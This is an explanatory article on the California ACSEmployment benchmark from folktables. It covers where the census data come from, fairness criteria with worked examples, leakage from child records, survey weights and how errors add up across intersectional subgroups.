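# The California Employment Prediction Task from the American Community Survey as a Benchmark for Subgroup Fairness

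## What is the California employment task and where does it come from?

The California employment task is a benchmark problem in machine learning. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, uses one Californian's answers to a US census survey to predict whether that person has a job. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study whether such programs treat some groups of people worse than others, use the task to compare ordinary classifiers with ones trained to treat groups more equally. The task comes from folktables, a Python package that turns public census records into ready-made prediction tasks. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) released the package with their paper *Retiring Adult*.

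An invented record gives the idea. A married woman of 34, born abroad and now a US citizen, holds a bachelor's degree and lives in the same house as a year ago. In the data she is a row of sixteen numbers:

| Feature | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Age (AGEP) | 34 | 34 years old |
| Education (SCHL) | 21 | Bachelor's degree |
| Marital status (MAR) | 1 | Married |
| Place in the household (RELP) | 0 | The person to whom the survey relates the other members |
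| Disability (DIS) | 2 | None |
| Parents' employment (ESP) | −1 | Missing, because the question covers only children living with parents |
| Citizenship (CIT) | 4 | Citizen by naturalisation |
| Moved in the past year (MIG) | 1 | No |
| Military service (MIL) | 4 | Never served |
| Ancestry (ANC) | 1 | Single ancestry |
| Nativity (NATIVITY) | 2 | Foreign born |
| Hearing difficulty (DEAR) | 2 | No |
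| Vision difficulty (DEYE) | 2 | No |
| Cognitive difficulty (DREM) | 2 | No |
| Sex (SEX) | 2 | Female |
| Race (RAC1P) | 6 | Asian alone |

The label, which is the correct answer, is 1 if the survey counts the person as a civilian at work and 0 otherwise. The classifier gets the sixteen features without the label and predicts 1 or 0. Ding and colleagues describe a seventeenth feature, on grandparents who live with their grandchildren, but *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) omits it from its list of features for the same task.

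The features leave out occupation, working hours and income, any of which would nearly reveal whether someone has a job, so the classifier has to rely on broader facts about a person's life. Two women with identical features can differ in whether they have a job, and a classifier that gives them both the same answer will be wrong about one of them. Ding and colleagues think that even the best possible classifier would have an error "almost certainly far from zero" on their tasks. Fairness research on this kind of data is therefore largely about who gets the wrong predictions.

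### The survey behind the records

The US Census Bureau sends the American Community Survey (ACS) to about 3.5 million households each year, and federal law requires them to answer. Topics include ancestry, citizenship, education, disability, housing, income and work. The bureau uses the responses to make the Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS), a set of anonymised individual records that anyone may download. A one-year file draws on roughly two-thirds of that year's responses and covers about 1 percent of the population, according to the bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021). It includes residents of nursing homes and college dormitories. The bureau protects confidentiality by removing names and addresses, truncating extreme values of some variables, limiting geographic detail and swapping a small number of records with similar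 ones from neighbouring areas.

PUMS is a sample, and each record has a weight that is needed to estimate figures for the whole population. The weight is not among the sixteen features, so a plain count of the task's records describes the sample and only approximates California's population.

Most work on the task uses the 2018 file. The 2024 file was released on December 4, 2025, according to IPUMS USA, which redistributes census data. The Census State Data Centers (2026) reported that the 2025 file still had no release date in October 2026. That file may not be fully comparable with earlier ones. *Census Bureau Sets Oct. 29 Release for 2025 American Community Survey* (2026) reports that the 2025 survey has new or modified content on educational attainment and the labour force. The task takes one of its features from the educational attainment content and its label from the labour force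 content.

### UCI Adult and the case for replacing it

The title *Retiring Adult* refers to UCI Adult, the dataset that folktables was meant to replace. Adult has 48,842 rows, each describing one person by fourteen attributes, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The earliest fairness paper that Ding and colleagues found using Adult is from 2009. That paper used the dataset partly because it records sensitive attributes such as sex and race. A much-cited 2013 paper made Adult more popular, and it became a standard example in fairness software toolkits. By 2021 it had appeared in more than 300 fairness papers.

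Adult's documentation traced the data only to a "1994 Census database", which could be any of several that the Census Bureau publishes. Ding and colleagues found the source by matching Adult's columns, one at a time, against more than 400 candidate variables in an annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, a smaller census survey that produces the official unemployment figures. Thirteen of the fifteen columns (the attributes plus the income label) matched exactly. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows and, unlike Adult, gives each person's actual income, which let them move the income threshold and see what changed.

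In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and Adult's threshold of $50,000 stood at the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. Always predicting an income under $50,000 would therefore have been right for about 76 percent of everybody, 88 percent of Black people and 89 percent of women. A standard logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, reached 85 percent accuracy overall, 91.4 percent on Black people and 92.7 percent on women. Although the model was more accurate on these two groups than overall, it improved on the constant prediction by only three or four points for them, compared with about nine points overall.

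The income threshold also affected the results of fairness interventions, which are changes to the data, the training or the decision thresholds that aim to shrink a measured gap between groups. Ding and colleagues tried three of them at a range of income thresholds. Closing the gaps reduced accuracy significantly more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. Researchers who tested only on Adult had therefore measured the loss of accuracy at a threshold where it happened to be low.

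The replacement consists of five tasks, each a yes-or-no prediction about one person:

- ACSIncome: whether a working person over 16 earns more than $50,000 a year, a threshold kept from Adult so that the task can stand in for it.
- ACSPublicCoverage: whether a person under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance.
- ACSMobility: whether a young adult, aged 18 to 35, lives at the same address as a year earlier.
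- ACSEmployment: whether a person is employed.
- ACSTravelTime: whether an employed person takes more than 20 minutes to get to work.

When it was released, the package offered 255 datasets per task, one for each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico in each survey year from 2014 to 2018. ACSEmployment is the largest of the five tasks, with 3,236,107 records nationwide in 2018. Corrada-Emmanuel counts 1,472,722 employed people among them, or 45.5 percent, so predicting that nobody is employed would be correct for only 54.5 percent of the national records.

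Researchers still use Adult. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark that includes the employment task, describes the ACS data as the improved version of Adult but keeps Adult to match earlier work. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, found that studies still commonly rely on Adult and two other old datasets. The likely reason, given in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), is that influential early papers used these datasets, which gave later researchers an incentive to test on data that everyone knew. Recent papers often use both Adult and ACS data. For example, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports results on 120 tasks from ACS data and then on a further set that includes Adult.

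### Why California

Researchers who want data from a single state often use California. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2024) report in *ACSEmployment* that California's 2018 file has 378,817 records, nearly 12 percent of the national total and more than any other state's. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) uses California alongside New York and Florida in experiments that divide people by race, sex and age at once.

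Fairness experiments need a large dataset because they split it into subgroups. Based on the figures in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025), 62 percent of people in California's 2018 income data are White, 17 percent Asian and 5 percent Black. If the employment file has a similar mix, it includes around 64,000 Asian and 19,000 Black Californians. A test set with a fifth of the records would then include about 3,800 Black people, and splitting them by sex and a few age bands would leave hundreds in each subgroup. In a small state, the same procedure can leave almost nobody. Ding and colleagues warn in the documentation for their data that conclusions drawn from the few members of a group in such a state "may be highly inaccurate".

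### How researchers measure error and fairness

To run an experiment, researchers first split the records at random into a training set and a test set. They fit the classifier on the training set, usually by choosing the model with the lowest average loss there, and then count its mistakes on the test set. Ding and colleagues used a common split, with 80 percent of each state's records for training and 20 percent for testing.

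Let Y be the true label (1 for employed, 0 for not employed), Ŷ the classifier's prediction and A the group to which a person belongs. P stands for a share of the people in the test set, and the vertical bar means "among those with". Five quantities describe how a classifier does:

- Error, P(Ŷ ≠ Y), is the share of wrong predictions among everyone.
- Group error, P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a), is the share of wrong predictions among the members of group a.
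- Base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of group a that is employed. It depends on the people alone and stays the same whatever the classifier does.
- True positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1), is the share of group a's employed members whom the classifier labels employed.
- False positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0), is the share of group a's members without a job whom it also labels employed.

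Three fairness criteria compare these rates between a group a and a group b:

- Demographic parity requires equal shares of positive predictions: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1).
- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and, in addition, equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 0).

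Demographic parity is the oldest of the three. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the other two in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was flawed. Their objections are easy to check with a small invented test set that has 100 people in group 1 and 50 in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, predicted employed | 48 | 16 |
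| Employed, predicted not employed | 12 | 4 |
| Not employed, predicted employed | 8 | 9 |
| Not employed, predicted not employed | 32 | 21 |
| Base rate | 60/100 = 60% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Group error | 20/100 = 20% | 13/50 = 26% |
| Share predicted employed | 56/100 = 56% | 25/50 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 20% | 9/30 = 30% |

The classifier gets 33 of 150 predictions wrong, an overall error rate of 22 percent. This average is closer to group 1's error rate because group 1 has twice as many people, and it does not show that group 2 has a higher error rate. Equal opportunity holds because the classifier correctly identifies 80 percent of employed people in both groups. Equalized odds fails because the classifier labels 30 percent of group 2's jobless members as employed, compared with 20 percent of group 1's. Demographic parity also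 fails because the share of people labeled employed differs by six percentage points between the groups.

One objection to demographic parity is that careless predictions can satisfy it. Here the classifier could reach parity by labelling any three more members of group 2 as employed, whether or not they had jobs, which would bring that group to 28 out of 50, or 56 percent. The other objection is that parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. A classifier with no errors would label 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2 as employed, so it would miss parity by twenty points, though it would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds.

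Partial improvements run into the same conflict. Suppose that a better model corrects three of the nine false positives in group 2. The group's false positive rate falls to 6/30, or 20 percent, and its error to 10/50, also 20 percent. Equalized odds now holds and the two groups have the same error, yet the share of group 2 predicted employed drops to 22/50, or 44 percent, and the gap in demographic parity doubles from six points to twelve. The arithmetic behind this is general. A group's share of positive predictions equals

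true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, subtracting one share from the other leaves

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates),

which here is (0.80 − 0.20) × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.12. With unequal base rates, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and demographic parity together only if its true and false positive rates are equal, and then its predictions carry no information about who in a group has a job.

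Papers usually report how far a criterion is from being met, and they measure this gap in different ways. Ding and colleagues measure demographic parity as the share of positive predictions among White people minus the share among Black people, so a positive value means White people receive positive predictions at a higher rate. For equalized odds, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the absolute gaps in the true and false positive rates, which gives a number between 0 and 2. For the table above, the sum is 0 + 0.10 = 0.10. These gaps are less reliable when any of the counts behind them is small. Group 2 has twenty employed members, so changing one prediction among them moves its true positive rate by five percentage points.

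## Who is in the data, and what counts as employed?

The label comes from a single survey variable, the employment status recode (ESR). It puts every person aged 16 or over into one of six classes and is blank for younger children. The task gives the label 1 to the first class only. Counts from IPUMS USA for the 2016 national file give an idea of who ends up where:

| ESR code | Meaning | Label | Records in 2016 | Share |
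|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civilian employed, at work | 1 | 1,419,268 | 45.0% |
| 2 | Civilian employed, with a job but not at work | 0 | 29,665 | 0.9% |
| 3 | Unemployed | 0 | 81,566 | 2.6% |
| 4 | Armed forces, at work | 0 | 10,549 | 0.3% |
| 5 | Armed forces, with a job but not at work | 0 | 78 | under 0.1% |
| 6 | Not in the labour force | 0 | 1,043,564 | 33.1% |
| Blank | Under 16 | 0 | 571,797 | 18.1% |

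A person counts as "at work" if they did at least one hour of work for pay or profit in the week before the survey, according to IPUMS USA's documentation for *EMPSTAT*, an employment variable built from the same answers. Fifteen hours of unpaid work in a family business also count. A student who worked one evening shift is therefore labelled 1, while a full-time nurse who spent the week on holiday is labelled 0, although the survey itself classes her as employed.

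The task thus defines employment more narrowly than the survey does. In the 2016 file, 40,292 people, or 2.8 percent of those with jobs, were labeled 0 because they were absent from work that week or served in the armed forces. A classifier that predicted exactly who had a job would get these people wrong, for an error rate of 1.3 percent over the whole file. That is small compared with the error rates of real classifiers on this task, but it may differ between groups. For instance, the absent include people recovering from health problems, so the label could be less accurate for disabled workers than for others.

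Most people with the label 0 are not unemployed in the usual sense. The survey counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and could have started work. In 2016, unemployed people made up 4.7 percent of those with the label 0, children under 16 made up 33 percent, and people outside the labour force made up 60 percent. IPUMS USA describes people outside the labour force as mostly homemakers, retired people, students without jobs, people permanently unable to work and people who choose not to work. The group also includes people who have given up looking for a job. A classifier can therefore do well on the task by recognising stages of life, and distinguishing jobseekers from similar people who have found work adds little to its score.

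The Census Bureau works out people's employment status from several answers rather than asking them to choose it. The form asks whether they worked last week, were temporarily absent from a job, looked for work and were available. When these answers are missing or contradict each other, the bureau uses editing rules to determine the status, and in some cases it has to fill one in, so some labels are educated guesses.

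### The features and what they give away

Four of the sixteen features describe a person's stage of life and place in a household: age, marital status, relationship to the household's reference person, and parents' employment. The relationship feature has eighteen codes, including ones for the reference person, relatives, lodgers and residents of institutions. The parents' employment feature records which parents a child lives with and whether those parents are in the labour force.

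Education has 24 levels, from no schooling to a doctorate. Four features cover disability: a general indicator and separate answers on hearing, vision and cognitive difficulty. Three others record citizenship, whether the person was born abroad, and ancestry. The ancestry feature records only whether someone reported one ancestry, several or none, not which ones. It also has a code for answers suppressed in 2018. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 ACS 1-Year PUMS Files ReadMe* (2019) links the suppression to data collection errors in Philadelphia County and Delaware, so California's records should not contain this code.

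Two features cover moves in the past year and military service, and the last two are sex and race. Researchers also use sex and race to define groups. The classifier receives both as inputs by default, though some researchers remove them. In the university exercise *Auditing Bias*, Chodrow (2025) removes race from the features and keeps it only as the group label, so that students can look for racial differences in a classifier trained without race.

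Some codes settle the label, or nearly settle it, because of how the survey works:

| Feature and code | Who has it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Age 0 to 15 | Children outside the employment questions | Always 0 |
| Military service 1 | People now on active duty | 0, because the armed forces have their own ESR codes |
| Military service missing | Everyone under 17 | 0, except for 16-year-olds at work |
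| Parents' employment 1 to 8 | Children living with a parent | Mostly 0 |
| Education missing | Children under 3 | Always 0 |
| Cognitive difficulty missing | Children under 5 | Always 0 |
| Moved in the past year missing | Babies under 1 | Always 0 |
| Relationship 16 | Residents of institutions | 0, as the survey places them outside the labour force |

Machine learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that a feature contains the answer and no real prediction is needed. Active duty is the oddest case, because soldiers work full time, yet a classifier that can single out the code for active duty will learn that they are "not employed". The armed forces made up only 0.3 percent of the 2016 records. Residents of institutions are another special group, since a classifier that labels everyone in a nursing home "not employed" is applying a census definition rather than making a prediction.

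The codes that mark children matter far more because children are numerous. The codes also overlap. A three-year-old has an age below 16, no military code, no answer to the cognitive question and usually an entry for parents' employment, so a classifier that missed one signal would find the others. All of this depends on the data including children, whom the task's published definition excludes.

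### The missing feature and the missing filter

Ding and colleagues restrict ACSEmployment to people between the ages of 16 and 90. The detailed specification also excludes people who are exactly 16 or 90. The task as commonly used departs from this definition and lacks the feature on grandparents.

NannyML's *US Census Employment dataset*, a tutorial for a package that monitors classifiers after release, loads the task directly from folktables. The printed output has sixteen feature columns and no column for grandparents. Ganesh and colleagues also report sixteen features for California. The loss is probably slight, because the missing feature is blank for everyone under 30 and for residents of institutions, which age and relationship already reveal. It would add information only about people 30 or older who live with a grandchild.

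The first five people in the same printout, all from Massachusetts, are 30, 24, 5, 5 and 83 years old. Both five-year-olds have the label False. NannyML applied no filter of its own that could have affected whether they were included, so the version of the package behind the tutorial included children. Chodrow builds an equivalent task by hand, with a preprocessing step that keeps every record unchanged, and gets 99,419 rows for Michigan.

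NannyML's printout also shows that missing values become 0. The five-year-olds have 0 for military service, and the adults have 0 for parents' employment. Neither feature uses 0 for anything else, so no information is lost. The invented record in the previous section instead has −1 for parents' employment, which is the value that code of this kind seems meant to produce. Chodrow passes −1 as the second argument to a function from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, but that argument controls whether the function copies the data. The replacement for missing values therefore stays at its default of 0.

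One tutorial cannot establish what every study used, but record counts can, and the national count shows that the task was not limited to people aged 17 to 89. Ding and colleagues report 3,236,107 records for 2018, which is 21,568 more than the whole national file contains. That file has 3,214,539 people of all ages, according to the sum of the 2018 frequencies in IPUMS USA's *US2018A_NWAV*, a table for a question about availability for work. The surplus probably arises because folktables includes Puerto Rico, which has a separate file, and leaves out the District of Columbia.

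The same table puts 571,858 people, or 17.8 percent, in a blank category. The category's name lists several reasons for a blank, but the category seems to consist of children under 16, because the 2016 file has almost the same number of them (571,797). Without these children, the 2018 file would have about 2.64 million records.

The California task also appears to include children, though this is an inference from the record count. The state had 39,512,223 residents in July 2019, of whom 22.7 percent were under 18, according to IndexMundi's *California Facts*, a copy of census figures. The public file covers about 1 percent of the population, so it should have roughly 395,000 Californians of all ages, or about 310,000 aged 17 and over. Ganesh and colleagues report 378,817 records. To get that many from people aged 17 and over alone, the file would need to cover more than 1.2 percent of them.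 A paper that uses the 2018 California data should therefore report about 379,000 records if it includes children and around 300,000 if it excludes them.

Ding and colleagues report 56.7 percent accuracy for the constant predictor, but predicting that nobody is employed would be right for only 54.5 percent of the 3,236,107 records. Removing the 571,858 children leaves 2,664,249 records, of which 55.3 percent are labeled employed, so "employed" becomes the better constant guess. Raising that share to 56.7 percent would require removing another 67,000 or so people without work. The published filter also drops 16-year-olds and people aged 90 and over. The file has about 36,000 children per year of age, so 16-year-olds could account for a little over half of the 67,000, and the oldest people, at around 1 percent of all records, could account for the rest.

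The most likely explanation is that Ding and colleagues counted the records before applying the age filter and measured accuracy after it. If so, their reported accuracies for this task are for adults only and cannot be compared with those in many later papers, which are for adults and children together.

### How children change the measured error

Suppose that a classifier gets every child right, which takes no more than a rule on age. If children make up a share c of the records, then

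overall error = (1 − c) × error among adults.

With c at 17.8 percent, the overall error is a little over four-fifths of the adult error. Ding and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.3 percent for logistic regression and 78.5 percent for gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. If those figures are for adults, adding children would change them roughly as follows:

| | Adults only | Children included (calculated) |
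|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Logistic regression | 74.3% | 78.9% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 78.5% | 82.3% |

Logistic regression's accuracy appears to rise by more than four points, and its lead over the constant prediction grows from 17.6 points to 24.4, although it is no better at predicting which adults work. This calculation assumes that predictions for adults stay the same. In practice, a model trained on both adults and children has to fit both. Because logistic regression applies the same feature weights to everyone, it could lose some accuracy on adults in order to predict children correctly.

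The effect is much larger in a group of young people. Suppose a study puts everyone under 35 into one age band. In California, 6.2 percent of residents are under 5 and 22.7 percent are under 18, which is about 1.25 percent per year of age in both cases. If the same rate holds up to 35, children under 16 make up 16/35, or 46 percent, of the band. The error for the band is then only 54 percent of the error among its members aged 16 to 34.

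Suppose a classifier is wrong about 26 percent of people aged 16 to 34 and 20 percent of people aged 35 to 59, so the younger band's error is six points higher. If children are included, the younger band's error drops to about 14 percent, six points lower than the older band's, even though the predictions for adults are the same. A study looking for the age band with the highest error would then miss the young adults, and a method that trains hardest on the worst band would focus on a different one.

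Racial groups also differ in age, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on children and has a 25 percent error rate on adults in each of two groups. If children are 25 percent of one group and 15 percent of the other, the overall error rates are 18.75 and 21.25 percent. This gap of 2.5 points comes entirely from the difference in the share of children, so it would not be sensible to respond by changing how the classifier treats adults in either group.

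Fairness criteria react to child records in different ways:

- The true positive rate does not change, because no child under 16 has the label 1. Equal opportunity therefore gives the same verdict with or without children, as long as the predictions for adults stay the same.
- The false positive rate falls. Children are about 32 percent of the zeros in the 2018 national data, so a rate of 30 percent among adults becomes about 20 percent overall. Equalized odds depends on this rate, and groups with more children get a larger reduction.
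- The share of people predicted employed falls in proportion to the number of children. If a classifier predicts employment for 60 percent of adults in both groups of the last example, the shares with children are 45 and 51 percent. Demographic parity held among the adults, and now it fails by six points.

In the last case, a method that enforces demographic parity over all ages would have to close a gap caused by including children in the data. It could do so only by changing predictions for adults or by predicting that some children are employed.

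The age filter removes most of the leakage by excluding children. Once everyone is at least 17, education, recent moves, military service and cognitive difficulty no longer have codes for missing values, and parents' employment applies to hardly anyone. Active duty and residence in an institution still reveal the label. A study of working life might well drop people in those two groups too, although the published definition keeps them.

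### Survey weights

Each record has a weight, PWGTP, which is roughly the number of residents the record represents. California's 378,817 records represent about 39.5 million people, so the average weight is about 104. Weights vary widely because the survey reaches some kinds of people more often than others. The first five people in Chodrow's Michigan file, who all live in institutions, dormitories or similar places, have weights of 8, 92, 26, 86 and 99.

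The standard folktables workflow makes the survey weights easy to forget. It takes the raw file, which has 286 columns in Chodrow's case, and returns only the features, the labels and each person's group. An experiment that uses this output unchanged counts every record equally.

Let eᵢ be 1 if the classifier is wrong about person i and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be that person's weight. The plain error is the average of the eᵢ. The weighted error, which estimates the error among residents, is

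Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The five Michigan weights add up to 311. If the classifier is wrong only about the first person, the plain error is 1/5, or 20 percent, and the weighted error is 8/311, or 2.6 percent. If it is wrong only about the fifth, the plain error is still 20 percent, but the weighted error is 99/311, or 32 percent. In general the two differ by

weighted error − plain error = Cov(w, e) / w̄,

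where Cov(w, e) is the covariance of weights and mistakes, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, and w̄ is the average weight. If mistakes are no more common among people with large weights than among people with small ones, the covariance is zero and the weights make no difference. If the classifier does worse on the kinds of people whom the survey underrepresents, the plain error is too low.

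Whether the survey weights matter depends on the claim. An unweighted count of errors is a reasonable way to compare two classifiers on the same benchmark records. Estimating the percentage of Black Californians a classifier would get wrong requires weights, because that claim is about the state's residents. Weights matter even within a single group, since its sampled members may differ in age or housing from the group as a whole. A model trained to minimise the unweighted average loss also fits the mix of people in the sample. Multiplying each person's loss by their weight would fit it to the mix in the state.

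Weights also affect how certain a result is. The file comes with 80 further sets of weights, called replicate weights, for measuring sampling error. A researcher computes the estimate x once with the main weights and then 80 more times, once with each replicate set, to get x₁ to x₈₀. The variance is

(4/80) × Σ (xᵣ − x)²,

and its square root is the standard error. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives the bureau's usual margin of error, at the 90 percent confidence level. Textbook formulas for the error of a percentage treat every record as an independent draw, but the survey takes in whole households, whose members often resemble one another.

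Records with very unequal weights provide less information than the same number of equally weighted records. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted records is (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². For the five people from Michigan, this gives 96,721/26,401, or about 3.7. The loss hardly matters for California as a whole, but it can noticeably widen the margin of error for a subgroup with a few dozen test records.

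## How are people divided into race, sex and age groups?

The number of test records in a subgroup depends on how researchers group the survey's codes. Ding and colleagues list nine race codes, two sex codes and ages in whole years from 0 to 99. Crossing all of them would give 9 × 2 × 100 = 1,800 groups. Three of the race codes cover American Indians and Alaska Natives, who have about 3,500 records in California, so their 600 groups would average about six records each. Researchers therefore merge codes before comparing groups.

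In *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, Samuel Deng and Daniel Hsu use six race groups, two sexes and three age bands: under 35, 35 to 59, and 60 or over. Splitting the six race groups by sex adds 12 groups, and splitting those 12 by age band adds 36, for a total of 54. A 62-year-old Black woman belongs to three groups: Black people, Black women, and Black women aged 60 or over. The 36 groups defined by race, sex and age are called leaf groups because they are at the ends of the branches when the division is drawn as a tree.

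The table gives the California count for each race group. The last two columns give the average count across each group's six leaves, first for all records and then for a test set containing a fifth of them.

| Race group | Raw race codes | Records | Share | Average leaf | Average leaf in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 231,232 | 61.5% | 38,539 | 7,708 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 6, 7 | 58,147 | 15.5% | 9,691 | 1,938 |
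| Some other race | 8 | 46,316 | 12.3% | 7,719 | 1,544 |
| Black | 2 | 18,831 | 5.0% | 3,139 | 628 |
| Two or more races | 9 | 17,978 | 4.8% | 2,996 | 599 |
| Native | 3, 4, 5 | 3,531 | 0.9% | 589 | 118 |
| Everyone | 1 to 9 | 376,035 | 100% | 10,445 | 2,089 |

The leaves vary in size. Deng and Hsu count 185,603 men and 190,432 women, and 164,324 people under 35, 124,293 aged 35 to 59 and 87,418 aged 60 or over, but do not break these counts down by race. If every race group had the same mix of sexes and ages, the largest leaf would be White women under 35, with about 51,000 records, and the smallest would be Native men aged 60 or over, with about 405, of which about 81 would be in the test set. The other states in the study have even fewer Native records, with 735 in New York and 589 in Florida, or an average of about 25 and 20 test records per leaf.

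Deng and Hsu's labels R7 ("other race") and R8 ("two or more races") correspond to raw codes 8 and 9. Selecting raw code 7 for R7 would return Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. The total number of records is 2,782 below the 378,817 in California's 2018 file, so the data probably come from another year. The under-35 band evidently includes children, because its 43.7 percent share of the records is too large for young adults alone.

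### How leaf errors add up

The 54 groups are nested: any two of them either have no members in common or one contains the other. For example, the group of Black people contains the group of Black women. Women and Black people overlap without either group containing the other, so "women" is not one of the 54 groups. It would be included if the division started with sex, which would give 2 + 12 + 36 = 50 groups. Deng and Hsu report similar findings for every order of the attributes.

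The 36 leaves are the same whatever the order of the attributes. Without the nesting requirement, a researcher could fix each attribute or leave it open, which gives (6 + 1) × (2 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 84 combinations, or 83 groups after excluding the case in which everything is left open. Each group is a union of leaves, so the leaf errors and sizes are enough to calculate its error.

Suppose that a group consists of leaves 1 to N, that leaf k has nₖ people and error eₖ, and that n is the sum of the nₖ. The classifier makes nₖeₖ mistakes in leaf k. Adding these up and dividing by n gives

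group error = Σ (nₖ / n) × eₖ.

The error rate of a coarse group is the average of its leaves' error rates, weighted by leaf size. For example, an invented test set might contain 800 Black women under 35, 600 aged 35 to 59 and 400 aged 60 or over. If the classifier's error rates on these leaves are 10, 25 and 15 percent, it makes 80 + 150 + 60 = 290 mistakes on the 1,800 Black women, an error rate of 16.1 percent.

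The same formula works for base rates and for the share of people predicted employed. For true positive rates, nₖ is the number of employed members in each leaf, and for false positive rates it is the number of members without a job. If the study uses survey weights, nₖ becomes the sum of the weights in the leaf.

The error in a larger group is an average of the errors in its leaves, so a classifier with an error of at most 20 percent in every leaf also has an error of at most 20 percent in every larger group. But a low error in a larger group does not guarantee a low error in each of its leaves. If a race group has six leaves of equal size and an error of 20 percent, the classifier could be wrong about everyone in one leaf and about only 4 percent of people in the other five. Across the whole state, if a classifier got every Native Californian wrong, those mistakes would account for less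 than one percentage point of its overall error.

### Gaps that cancel out

Averaging can also make real differences vanish from a comparison. Suppose that a test set has 100 people in each combination of two races and two sexes, with these errors:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Black | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both races | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The gaps between the races and between the sexes are both zero, but the classifier is wrong three times as often about Black men as about Black women, and three times as often about White women as about White men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) described this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. A classifier can look fair on a convenient set of groups and be unfair on their intersections, which the title compares to drawing voting districts to favour one party. Deng and Hsu credit that work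 and a paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues from the same year with starting research on fairness across intersecting subgroups.

When one group is much larger than another, a small difference in the large group can hide a big one in the small group. California's file has 12.3 times as many White people as Black people. In a hypothetical example, each race is half men and half women and has an error rate of 20 percent. The error rate is 21 percent for White men, 19 percent for White women, 7.7 percent for Black men and 32.3 percent for Black women. Across both races combined, men and women then have equal error rates, because the two-point difference among White people offsets the opposite difference of almost 25 points among Black people.

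Checking pairs of attributes can also miss differences in error between leaves. In a hypothetical example, two races, two sexes and two age bands divide people into eight leaves of equal size. The error is 10 percent for young White men and switches between 10 and 30 percent with each change of race, sex or age, so it is 30 percent for old White men and 10 percent for old White women. Every group defined by one or two attributes then has an error of 20 percent, and the differences appear only in the eight leaves.

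The 36 leaves can also hide differences, for example between people with and without a degree. Deng and Hsu also use a division with four education levels in place of the age bands, which makes 66 groups. Using age and education together would produce 144 leaves. An average Native leaf would then have 147 records, with 29 in the test set, too few to measure its error reliably.

### Age and the race gap in employment

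Race groups can differ in employment because they differ in age. Deng and Hsu's counts give a rough idea of how much age matters. Their California data for the income task cover people over 16 who worked in the past year and had an income above $100. Dividing each group's count in these data by its count in the employment task gives the approximate share of the group that worked during the year, assuming both counts come from the same year's file. These shares are not the employment task's base rates, because that task's label concerns work in a single week.

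| Group | Employment task | Income task | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 164,324 | 65,087 | 40% |
| 35 to 59 | 124,293 | 97,507 | 78% |
| 60 or over | 87,418 | 27,593 | 32% |
| Men | 185,603 | 101,125 | 54% |
| Women | 190,432 | 89,062 | 47% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 58,147 | 31,039 | 53% |
| White | 231,232 | 118,212 | 51% |
| Some other race | 46,316 | 23,285 | 50% |
| Black | 18,831 | 8,656 | 46% |
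| Native | 3,531 | 1,585 | 45% |
| Two or more races | 17,978 | 7,410 | 41% |

The age bands differ by up to 46 points and the race groups by only 12. The figure for people of two or more races is probably low largely because that group includes many children.

To see how age alone can create a gap, give two invented groups the same employment rate in each band and different age mixes:

| Age band | Employment rate in both groups | Share of group A | Share of group B |
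|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 40% | 35% | 60% |
| 35 to 59 | 78% | 45% | 25% |
| 60 or over | 32% | 20% | 15% |

Group A's overall employment rate is 0.35 × 40 + 0.45 × 78 + 0.20 × 32 = 55.5 percent, and group B's is 48.3 percent. The rates differ by 7.2 points even though, within each age band, people in the two groups are equally likely to work.

Differences in age can also hide a gap. If group A's employment rate were 7.2 points lower in every age band, both groups would have an overall rate of 48.3 percent. The groups would then have equal base rates, even though members of group A were less likely to work than members of the other group in the same age band.

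Demographers separate the two effects with a decomposition. Let aₖ and bₖ be the shares of groups A and B in age band k, and let rₖ and sₖ be their employment rates there. The difference in overall rates is

Σ (aₖ − bₖ) × (rₖ + sₖ)/2 + Σ (rₖ − sₖ) × (aₖ + bₖ)/2.

The first sum is the part due to age mix and the second is the part due to different rates at the same age. In the table, the first sum is 7.2 points and the second is zero.

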